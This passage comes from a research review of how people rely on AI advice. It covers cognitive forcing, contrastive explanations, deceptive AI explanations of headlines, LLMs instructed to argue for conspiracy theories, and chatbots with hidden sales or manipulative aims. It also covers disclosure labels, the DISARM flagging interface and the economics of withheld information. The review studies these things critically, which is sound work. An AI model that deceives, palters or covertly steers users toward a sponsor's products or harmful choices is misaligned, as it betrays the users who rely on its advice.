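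They attribute the good discrimination in all three groups to the evidence. This is plausible, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where sources improved discrimination, people clicked on a link only 22% to 28% of the time. Documents in the same window take less effort to open than a link to another site, so the cost-benefit account predicts that people would open them more often, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

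### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make AI advice harder to accept through cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they have to think about a decision. For example, a system can ask for their own answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared three such designs with two ordinary ways of presenting explanations. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance. On average, it helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a personality trait that means enjoying mental effort.

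According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, the forcing designs also made people less likely to accept correct advice. This suggests that the designs increased people's caution more than they improved their judgment. Participants also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for any company that wants people to keep using its product. Srinivasan and Thomason found a similar imbalance with forced pauses, which reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

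Most judge-adviser experiments already include a mild form of cognitive forcing, because participants must answer before they see the advice. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment did this and still moved further toward wrong advice when it came with an explanation, so answering first does not guarantee that people will scrutinise the advice they then read.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) also points out that a system that delays its recommendation still explains only the option it recommends, so the user learns little about the alternatives.

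*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tried to make people think by leaving out part of an AI's explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants saw the AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

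This ranking suggests that explanations help mainly by making advice easier to check, rather than by making people think harder. If having to think were the main benefit, the partial explanation should have done best, because it left people more to work out. It did worse than the full one, which fits with it saving people only part of the work of checking. A partial explanation could still be a good choice when a system can't produce a full one.

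It is also unclear whether any of these methods keep working over time. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mainly tested them within single sessions. Someone who has to type an answer before every recommendation may put less thought into the answer by the hundredth time.

### Explanations fitted to the user

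An ordinary explanation gives everyone the same reasons, whatever they already believe. A contrastive explanation compares the recommendation with a particular alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) used the mistake a person was most likely to make as the alternative.

In one experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training for her, but pilates was better because it does more for flexibility. The ordinary explanation listed everything that made pilates suitable, including points on which the two exercises did not differ.

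Participants also answered questions without AI before and after the main task, so the researchers could measure what they had learned. After adjustment for their earlier scores, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the final questions right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who had worked without AI throughout.

Over-reliance, however, was no lower with contrastive explanations. This may be partly because of how the AI's errors were designed. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise people were most likely to choose on their own, and the explanation compared it with another wrong exercise, so users never saw an argument for the right answer. The measure also counted every match with the AI's wrong answer as over-reliance, even though some users would have made the same mistake without advice.

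A comparison may help users catch more errors if it includes a real argument against the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced over-reliance.

Srinivasan and Thomason gave users reasons for or against a recommendation only when they seemed to need them. Each layperson answered 30 science questions, and each doctor made 30 diagnoses, with help from a simulated assistant. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. The assistant then gave reasons for its next recommendation if trust was low, or reasons the recommendation might be wrong if trust was high.

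These adjustments reduced inappropriate reliance (over-reliance and under-reliance together) by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Both figures are best cases, and each condition had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. But the approach can work without identifying which of the assistant's answers are wrong, because it relies only on the tendency of highly trusting people to check too little and distrustful people to reject too much. Consistent with this, people in the fact-checking experiment who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less often.

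In practice, a chatbot would struggle to know when to intervene. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate people's trust from their behavior during the task but could not do so accurately, so a chatbot would have to ask users how much they trust it. Users of a real chatbot also seldom learn the right answer after each question, so their trust may depend less on the chatbot's accuracy.

### When no complete check exists

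The strongest objection to relying on checkable explanations is that many hard decisions may not have any. Fok and Weld accept this, and say that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation. No explanation can verify a prediction that a defendant will be arrested again, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, but a patient may lack the knowledge to recognise it. On this view, the maze experiments found a real effect, but it does not occur in many of the decisions people most want help with.

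A user can often check part of an answer. If a chatbot says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, the user can verify the answer quickly. In medicine, Zhang and colleagues point to a system that gave references to the medical literature with its recommendations, which resembles how clinicians check suggestions from colleagues. Fok and Weld expect that a line showing 90% of the route through a maze would help, because the user would only have to solve the rest.

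But a partial check helps only if it is relevant to the question the user must answer. Fok and Weld describe a maze in which the user must find the nearest of three exits. A line to the recommended exit shows that a route exists, but not that it is the shortest. They predict that this line would not help people do better than the AI alone, but that lines to all three exits would.

Some claims in financial advice are easier to check than others. An investor can confirm in a minute that a fund charges 0.2% a year by looking at its documents. To confirm that this is the lowest charge among forty funds, the investor has to compare all forty. The investor can't confirm in advance that the fund will perform best over the next twenty years, but may feel surer of that prediction after checking the charge than the check justifies.

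## Persuasive arguments for false claims and hidden aims

Checking an explanation is harder when someone has instructed the adviser to make one conclusion look good. Suppose a chatbot recommends the savings fund with the 1.5% charge. It may have made a mistake when comparing the funds. It may be an open advocate that introduces itself as the fund provider's sales assistant and argues for the fund as instructed. Or it may have the same instructions but present itself as impartial, hiding its aim. All three chatbots could give the same reasons for recommending the fund.

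Only the adviser with the hidden aim also withholds information about itself, since a mistaken adviser has no other aim to reveal and an open advocate has already revealed its aim. Users need this information to judge how much the recommendation is worth as evidence. When Greubel and colleagues neutrally asked their chatbot to pick the better of two index funds, it was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases. In their experiment, a random draw decided which fund it would promote, so its recommendation was right only about half the time. Someone who knew about the draw could ignore the recommendation and judge only the arguments, while someone who didn't might trust the recommendation as expert advice.

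Most experiments that assign a model a side to argue involve some concealment, because experimenters usually tell participants about the assignment only afterwards. The experiments differ in whether the model also serves someone's interests.

### What an argument adds to a false label

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more persuasive an AI system's false statement becomes when it comes with an argument. Each of 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports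 that 289 people saw only the verdict ("This is true" or "This is false"), while 300 also saw an explanation supporting it.

The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is true because". They randomly chose which participants saw explanations, and there was no conversation that could have had its own effect. This makes the experiment the cleanest test of what an argument adds to deception.

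The regression coefficients give these average final ratings:

| Headline and label | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headline, labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |

Compared with a right label, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. With explanations, these effects grew by 0.32 and 0.40 points, to 1.03 and 1.41. The effects on true headlines are calculated from the paper's interaction terms, −1.72 and −0.72, which show how far the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. Adding these terms to the effects on false headlines gives 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40.

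People who saw wrong labels without explanations still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones. When the wrong labels came with deceptive explanations, people believed the false headlines more than the true ones. Explanations also slightly strengthened the effect of correct labels, much as explanations given in good faith increased acceptance of both correct and wrong advice.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones. Ratings did move further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. But as with Khanna and colleagues' medical students, people who already agreed with correct advice had less room to move, so the result doesn't show that false arguments are more convincing than true ones to someone with no prior view.

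The added effect of explanations was also less clear in a parallel experiment, in which 610 people rated trivia statements. Wrong labels alone had larger effects there, raising belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.38, and explanations did not significantly add to them. People may have had so little basis for judging trivia that the label was enough to change their ratings. At least one item also seems to have been misclassified. The earlier version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange.

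Danry and colleagues then compared logically valid and invalid explanations. They call an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is right. One invalid explanation supported a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's plans to expand. It was that Newsmax had backed Trump and hired his former campaign manager, which could both be true even if Newsmax had no plans to expand.

Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when they were logically invalid (p = 0.02). For true headlines, a further coefficient of 0.31 (p = 0.13) nearly cancels this difference, so valid and invalid explanations seem to have misled people about equally. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise bad logic, but these results are weak evidence that it would help. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones accompanied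 different headlines, some of which may have been harder to believe. The paper's text also limits this analysis to ratings made with explanations, but its regression table lists all 11,780 ratings, including those from people who saw none.

People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Wrong labels had more effect on people who trusted the AI more, but trust made no detectable difference to the added effect of the explanation.

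### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also respond to a person's particular doubts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such conversations in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

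The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Ordinary, told to state only accurate information | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

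In the first two experiments, the model was about as effective at promoting a theory as at arguing against one. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants did not seem to notice anything wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for a theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and considered both versions of the model equally unbiased.

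Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting theories, but it remained about as effective at arguing against them. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the ordinary model's. By these figures, somewhat more than half of the overall reduction came from weaker arguments, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to the model's refusals.

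The remaining 4.6 points show that a model can mislead people with mostly true statements (paltering). False claims also do not seem to have been the main source of persuasion in the fourth experiment, which tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. About 41% of Claude's claims supporting the theories were false, compared with more than 80% for the other two, yet Claude was at least as persuasive. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was meant to persuade.

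No group in these experiments discussed its theory with a model that took no side. Costello and colleagues omitted a comparison group because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. But discussing the theory itself might change belief even if the model takes no side. If such a discussion lowered belief by 2 points, for example, then in the first experiment the arguments for a theory would have added 15.6 points and the arguments against it would have removed only 10.1. The 25.7-point difference between the two groups would still come from the opposing instructions, but the two kinds of argument would no longer be equally powerful.

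The first experiment also had a more encouraging result. After participants had heard arguments for a theory, they learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People outside an experiment would seldom receive such an immediate and personal correction.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard arguments against it. After they heard arguments for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may need more convincing to repeat a claim in public than to believe it privately.

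### Advisers with hidden aims

To separate the effect of an adviser's arguments from the effect of the conversation itself, researchers need a comparison group that discusses the same choice with an agent that is not trying to influence their decision.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

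A neutral agent tried to help the user. A manipulative agent had a hidden instruction to steer the user toward a particular harmful option, and a second version of this agent also received a list of established psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
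| Financial: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

In the financial decisions, 61.4% of people with the manipulative agent moved to a harmful option. The agent was not responsible for all of these moves, because 28.3% of people with the neutral agent also moved to a harmful option, which leaves a difference of 33 points. The paper's abstract gives different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would make the difference about 27 points. Either difference includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice, because the neutral agent was trying to help people choose well.

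The list of tactics did not make the agent more effective, so a bad actor would need little expertise in psychology. The list may have made the agent's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked when the agent had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had only a hidden aim. Most people still called both agents helpful.

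In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested persuasion in real shopping, where the options were less obviously harmful. Across two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones.

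| How the system presented sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

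Switching from search to the chatbot with neutral descriptions raised sponsored choices by only 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised them by another 34.4 points. The chatbots' arguments therefore account for nearly all of the difference between 22% and 61%.

The models praised the sponsored books, described the other books flatly and added cautions about them. The flat descriptions and the cautions were the strongest predictors that someone would choose a sponsored book. This does not prove that they caused the choice, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. The concealing chatbot used these and other tactics less, which may explain why it persuaded fewer people.

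Salvi and colleagues did not show that people ended up with books they disliked. In each group, between 30% and 39% of people kept their book when offered $1 instead, and the groups did not differ significantly. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Promotion could do more harm when a company pays for it because its product would not sell otherwise.

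Greubel and colleagues' experiment removes this ambiguity because one fund was always better for the amounts a participant had chosen to invest. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 45 units at a time, the first provider is better, because (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1, while (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone investing 100, the second is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. The index's performance multiplies both results equally, so it doesn't affect which provider is better.

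Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. This rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. Even people who were good at the task were vulnerable. Among those investing enough for the second provider to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% chose correctly when the chatbot promoted the worse provider.

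Every chatbot in this experiment promoted one of the providers, so no group used a neutral one. The 52.8-point difference between 87.2% and 34.4% measures the effect of reversing the chatbot's aim. But comparisons between using a chatbot and getting no advice also include any effect of discussing the fees, which might have helped people choose well even if the chatbot had recommended neither provider.

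### Telling users about the aim

A hidden aim is information the user lacks, so one remedy is to disclose it. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled each one "Sponsored". This group chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than the group without a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1, so a moderate benefit is possible. The comparison is also weaker than one within a single experiment, because the researchers tested the two groups in separate experiments about two weeks apart. Even with the warning, more than half of the group chose a sponsored book.

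To test disclosure, Greubel and colleagues presented the chatbot to some investors as a service from their bank and told them that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2% of these investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who had no such information. Given the uncertainty in this estimate, disclosure could still have raised the share by up to about 9 percentage points. Disclosure did not significantly change choices when the chatbot promoted the better provider either.

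The disclosure was vague because it omitted the size of the bonus and which choice would trigger it. Investors knew that the bank had an interest, but not whether it conflicted with their own. Rejecting the chatbot's recommendation would therefore have been a mistake whenever the chatbot promoted the better provider.

A more specific disclosure did reduce persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two disclosure cards for a chatbot that argued about a policy on behalf of a campaign. Both cards identified the chatbot as an AI, and one also disclosed its intent to persuade and its practices. Persuasion was 6.83 points lower with the more detailed card (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26), and people who saw that card were more aware that the chatbot was trying to influence them. The experiment found no evidence that the reduction depended on whether people had supported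 the policy beforehand.

These results do not necessarily conflict. The reduction in the book experiment was similar in size, although it was in choices rather than opinions, and its wider interval included zero. The content of the disclosure may also matter. A "Sponsored" label shows which product someone has paid to promote, but not which sentences in the conversation are part of the promotion. Salvi and colleagues think that people noticed the labels but did not consider them when judging the chatbot's arguments.

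People's choices after the book experiment support this explanation. The researchers told everyone the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, then offered the $1 again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had already seen warnings and labels. People in that group apparently learned something from the fuller account that they had not learned from the labels. Among people who had used the search engine, the share fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant.

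### Flagging manipulation during the conversation

An interface can also point out manipulation in individual messages. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested this with 488 people who asked an AI agent for advice. The agent's hidden aim was to make them agree more with a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the agent could be manipulative. The interface, called DISARM, then tagged replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a reply to see the relevant words, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

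Users' beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the agent's aim on a 0 to 100 scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. This effect is larger than in any of the disclosure experiments, perhaps because users could see both the agent's aim and how particular sentences served it. Users also trusted the agent's intentions less with DISARM, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 without it. They confronted the agent about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. More often, they disputed its arguments or asked for something more specific.

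The agent planned its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and the interface took its flags directly from this plan, which a real product would be unable to do. The researchers had also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, but an AI classifier hardly agreed with two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. A browser extension that monitored another company's chatbot would have to rely on such a classifier.

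The experiment also had no group that talked to an honest agent, with or without flags. It therefore can't separate the effect of the agent's persuasion from that of the conversation itself, or show whether flags help people tell good advice from bad. A notice that the chatbot could be manipulative might make people reject honest advice too. If the flags were often wrong, users who heeded them could stop relying too much on a manipulative adviser but start relying too little on a good one.

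## Missing information the user is told about

The DISARM interface told users about the adviser's hidden incentive, but users can also work out an incentive for themselves when they are told that information is missing. If a chatbot recommends a savings fund and adds that the provider has not disclosed the annual charge, a user may wonder why a provider with a low charge would keep it secret. Economists formalized this suspicion around 1980. Their argument implies that the user should assume the charge is as high as it could be.

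### The unravelling argument

Economists call this argument unravelling, and it has four premises:

1. The adviser knows the missing fact.
2. The adviser can stay silent but can't lie.
3. The adviser wants to look as good as possible, and disclosure costs nothing.
4. The user knows all this, knows the range of possible values, and thinks it through.

Sah and Read add in *Mind The (Information) Gap* that everyone must agree on what counts as good. Calorie counts on a menu may not meet this condition, because fewer calories are not always better.

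Suppose that sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A user who thinks nothing of a seller's silence will assume average quality, which is 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by disclosing, so the sellers who stay silent are those between 0 and 50, whose average is 25. A user who realises this will lower the estimate to 25, which gives the sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose too:

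| Round | User's estimate for a silent seller | Sellers who still gain from silence | Their true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Below 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | Below 25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Below 12.5 | 6.25 |

The estimate halves each time and falls below 1 in the seventh round. It can only settle at 0, because any higher estimate would overrate the sellers who still prefer to stay silent.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes two conditions under which unravelling stops early, one of which is that disclosure is costly. If proving quality costs a seller the equivalent of 10 points, sellers with quality below 20 do better by staying silent, and the right estimate of a silent seller's quality is 10.

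The other is that the user can't tell whether the seller knows the fact. Suppose that 25 of 100 sellers don't know their own quality, which averages 50. Of the 75 who do know, the 25 with quality below 33 stay silent, and their quality averages about 17. Half of the silent sellers therefore don't know their quality and half are hiding it, so the right estimate for a silent seller is (50 + 17) ÷ 2, or about 33. This case matters for chatbots, which may leave out a figure because they don't have it.

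### Charity towards silence

In experiments, the fourth premise fails most clearly. Montero and Sheth, in *Naivety about hidden information*, note that unravelling requires consumers to be extremely sceptical about undisclosed information, and that earlier research found them not sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found the same in a simple game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting when senders disclosed nothing. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and the amount they withheld was closely related to their predictions.

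Experience withholding information does not seem to help people notice when others do it. In a study by Gurney and Loewenstein (2017), people whose reward depended on recognizing that someone who stayed silent was hiding something were no more likely to do so if they had strategically withheld information themselves.

Sah and Read tested how the description of missing information changes people's estimates. In their first experiment, 493 people saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings and guessed the missing one. The average guess was 77.0 out of 100 when the researchers had removed the rating at random and 75.9 when the doctor "did not provide" it. This difference was not statistically significant, even though only the doctor might have been trying to hide something. The average fell to 70.4 when the doctor "refused to provide" the rating, although both wordings describe the same choice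 by the doctor.

A second experiment, with 1,104 people, measured how much a doctor could gain from silence. Ratings for trustworthiness ranged from 51 to 99. Some participants saw the doctor's rating and others saw a gap, and all of them said how likely they would be to choose the doctor. The researchers then calculated the break-even rating, at which disclosure and silence would make people equally likely to choose the doctor:

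| What appeared in place of the rating | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| A blank space | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

Full unravelling would put the break-even rating at 51. The estimates depend on a straight line fitted to only three disclosed ratings, but a direct comparison supports them. People gave an average likelihood of 49 out of 100 for a doctor who openly refused to disclose a rating, compared with 35 for one who disclosed a terrible rating of 52.

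Many people seem to complete about one round of the argument. In the third experiment, 709 people considered a doctor whose rating, on a scale of one to five stars, was missing. On average, they thought the doctor would have disclosed a rating of about 3.2 stars or higher, and they estimated the hidden rating at about 2.6. They understood that a doctor with a good rating would have shown it, but did not conclude that a doctor with three stars should then show it too. When asked why the rating was missing, only one of the 709 followed the argument to its conclusion that the rating was one star.

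In a fourth experiment, Sah and Read report the maximum scepticism that the theory predicts. The 117 students could compare four doctors, one of whom had a low trustworthiness rating and a strong conflict of interest. Students' average likelihood of choosing this doctor was 45 out of 100 when the profile disclosed both facts, 48 when it said the doctor "declined to disclose" them, and 67 when the spaces were blank.

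The comparison clearly made students more suspicious of an explicit refusal, but the claim of maximum scepticism is too strong. The doctor's hidden trustworthiness rating was 50 on a scale that started at 30, so students treated the missing information as about as bad as it was, rather than as the worst possible. Each group also had only about 29 students. The 3-point difference has a 95% interval from roughly −10 to +17, so silence may still have helped the doctor considerably.

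Some charity toward people who withhold information is justified, because those with good information don't always disclose it. The American Economic Association's *When less is more* (2018) discusses why a five-star restaurant would not disclose a good inspection score. When Sah and Read asked 310 people to play the doctor, 88% disclosed a trustworthiness rating of 80, 54% disclosed a 70, and 28% disclosed a 50. If these three ratings were equally common, the doctors who didn't disclose would have an average rating of about 60, and a patient who assumed the scale's minimum of 30 would underestimate all of them. However, the experiment included no doctors rated below 50, and adding some would lower this average.

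Even without such a comparison, people in work by John, Barasz and Norton (cited by Sah and Read) assumed the worst about individuals who chose not to answer sensitive personal questions, such as whether they had ever cheated on a tax return. Refusing to answer a direct question may prompt more suspicion than leaving part of a profile blank.

### Hearing about a gap in conversation

In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) tested whether people react differently when they learn that information is missing from a conversation instead of a listing. In two experiments, some participants imagined choosing a restaurant whose hygiene grade was missing. In the third, some considered hiring a dog-walker who had no customer reference. Other participants saw or heard the grade or reference.

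| Date and participants | How the listing described the gap | How the conversation described it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017, 1,811 people | A dash, or "Not Reported by Owner" | Restaurant host on the phone: "We don't have a sanitation inspection grade", or "I'm not prepared to share that information" |
| March 2019, 905 people | "Not Reported by Owner" | Google Assistant: the owner "decided to not report" the grade |
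| September 2019, 801 people | The dog-walker "has not enabled the customer references feature" | Google Assistant, with the same statement |

In all three experiments, people who learned from a conversation that information was missing were significantly less willing to choose the restaurant or dog-walker than people who learned it from a listing. They were also significantly more likely to remember that the information was missing.

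The article plots the average ratings without stating them in the text, but the group sizes give a rough minimum for the effect. The second experiment had about 100 people per condition and used a scale from 0 to 100. If the standard deviation was about 25, as in Sah and Read's experiments, two groups would have to differ by about 7 points for the result to be significant. For the third experiment, the text reports log odds of correct recall of 1.566 among people who heard from Google Assistant that there was no reference, which means that about 83% of them remembered this.

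In the first experiment, hearing the host pause before refusing to share the grade made participants significantly less willing to eat at the restaurant than hearing the same refusal without a pause. Other participants received both the phone call and the listing, and the listing weakened the effect of the call.

The first experiment alone could not show that conversation caused the difference. "I'm not prepared to share that information" is blunter than "Not Reported by Owner", and Sah and Read's results show that blunter wording lowers people's estimates by itself. The speaker also worked for the restaurant. The third experiment, which was preregistered, removed both problems by using the same source and the same sentence in both formats, so it is the best evidence that the format matters.

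### Suspicion or attention

Gurney and colleagues think conversation leads people to ask why a speaker is holding something back. Listeners routinely interpret what someone says by considering what the person could have said instead. If a restaurant reports that nobody saw rats in the kitchen on three days last week, most people will suspect that somebody saw them on the other days. The researchers combine this idea with an older theory of persuasion, in which people gradually learn to recognise sales tactics and discount what they hear when they notice one. A conversation may remind people of these tactics more readily than a table does.

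The pause is the strongest support for this account. It suggests that the host is reluctant to answer, but adds no information about the kitchen. People who heard it were also more likely to mention the hygiene grade when explaining their rating.

Conversation may also simply make people notice each fact, because listeners hear every sentence of a recording while readers can skip lines in a listing. Two results fit this explanation. In the first experiment, people reacted more strongly to the grade when they heard it in a conversation than when they read it in the listing, even when nothing was missing. They rated the restaurant higher if the grade was an A and lower if it was a C. In the third, people mentioned the reference more often in their explanations if they had heard Google Assistant, but this increase was no larger when the reference was missing than when it was present.

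In the second experiment, however, conversation did not make people more sensitive to grades that were present. But that experiment used only the grades A and B, which gave people less to react to. Sound can't be the whole explanation either, since screenshots of a written chat with Google Assistant also lowered ratings, though less than the recordings did.

Both effects could be real, since a person has to notice that information is missing before wondering why. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask participants why they think the information is missing. Gurney and colleagues instead counted how often people mentioned the grade or reference, but someone can mention a missing grade without suspecting anyone of hiding it.

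It's also unclear whether the more suspicious participants judged better. The restaurants with missing grades had no true grade, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people avoided dirty kitchens or clean ones whose owners hadn't reported a grade.

### From Google Assistant to current chatbots

All the choices were hypothetical. Gurney and colleagues respond that a meta-analysis of economic evaluations found no meaningful difference between hypothetical and real choices. This eases the concern about the ratings more than the concern about memory and attention, because someone really choosing where to eat may search a listing for the hygiene grade more carefully than a survey participant would.

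A more serious limitation is that participants only read or listened to someone else's conversation with the assistant. They could not ask it why the grade was missing or whether other restaurants had reported theirs. The researchers programmed its replies in 2019, before chatbots based on large language models became common. Users of current chatbots can ask both questions, and Sah and Read's fourth experiment suggests that the second would be useful, because learning that 39 of 40 funds publish their charges makes it much more suspicious that the remaining fund does not.

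Current chatbots also mix the two formats. If a chatbot compares forty funds in a table and puts a dash where one charge should be, people may react as mildly as they did to the listing, even though the table is part of a conversation. Gurney and colleagues also raise the possibility that a speaker could distract people from an omission by adding a lot of trivial information, which long chatbot answers often contain.

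Information can also be missing from a chatbot's answer for several reasons. Google Assistant told participants that the owner had decided not to report the grade, so they knew who had withheld it. If a chatbot says only that it has no current figure for a fund's charge, the provider may have withheld the figure, the chatbot may have failed to find it, or the chatbot's company may prefer not to show it. Strong suspicion of the fund makes sense only in the first case. A chatbot could help by stating where it looked and whether the provider publishes the charge, though one with a hidden aim could misreport this too.

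In the closest experiments with current models, the system refused to answer some questions entirely. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people did not take these refusals as a sign of caution, since they rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. These experiments did not test whether people would draw conclusions about a fund from one missing fact in otherwise complete advice. The Google Assistant experiments remain the more direct evidence on that, but they apply only when the chatbot mentions the missing fact.

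## Omissions the user cannot see

When AI advice leaves something out without saying so, the user sees no gap that might make them suspicious. An answer that omits a fund's 1.5% annual charge can look the same as one about a fund whose charge is too small to matter.

But every answer leaves something out, and a good short answer leaves out a lot. An omission counts as withholding, and not just brevity, when three conditions hold:

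1. The fact would change the user's decision.
2. The assistant had the fact.
3. Nothing in the answer signals that something is missing.

If a chatbot never found the charge, the second condition fails, and the chatbot omitted the charge only because it didn't know about it. If it adds that the fund has costs it hasn't listed, the third condition fails, and the user can ask about them. None of the conditions concerns intent. The user is equally uninformed whether the chatbot omits the charge to promote the fund or to save space.

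### A short answer that keeps the warning and a long one that loses it

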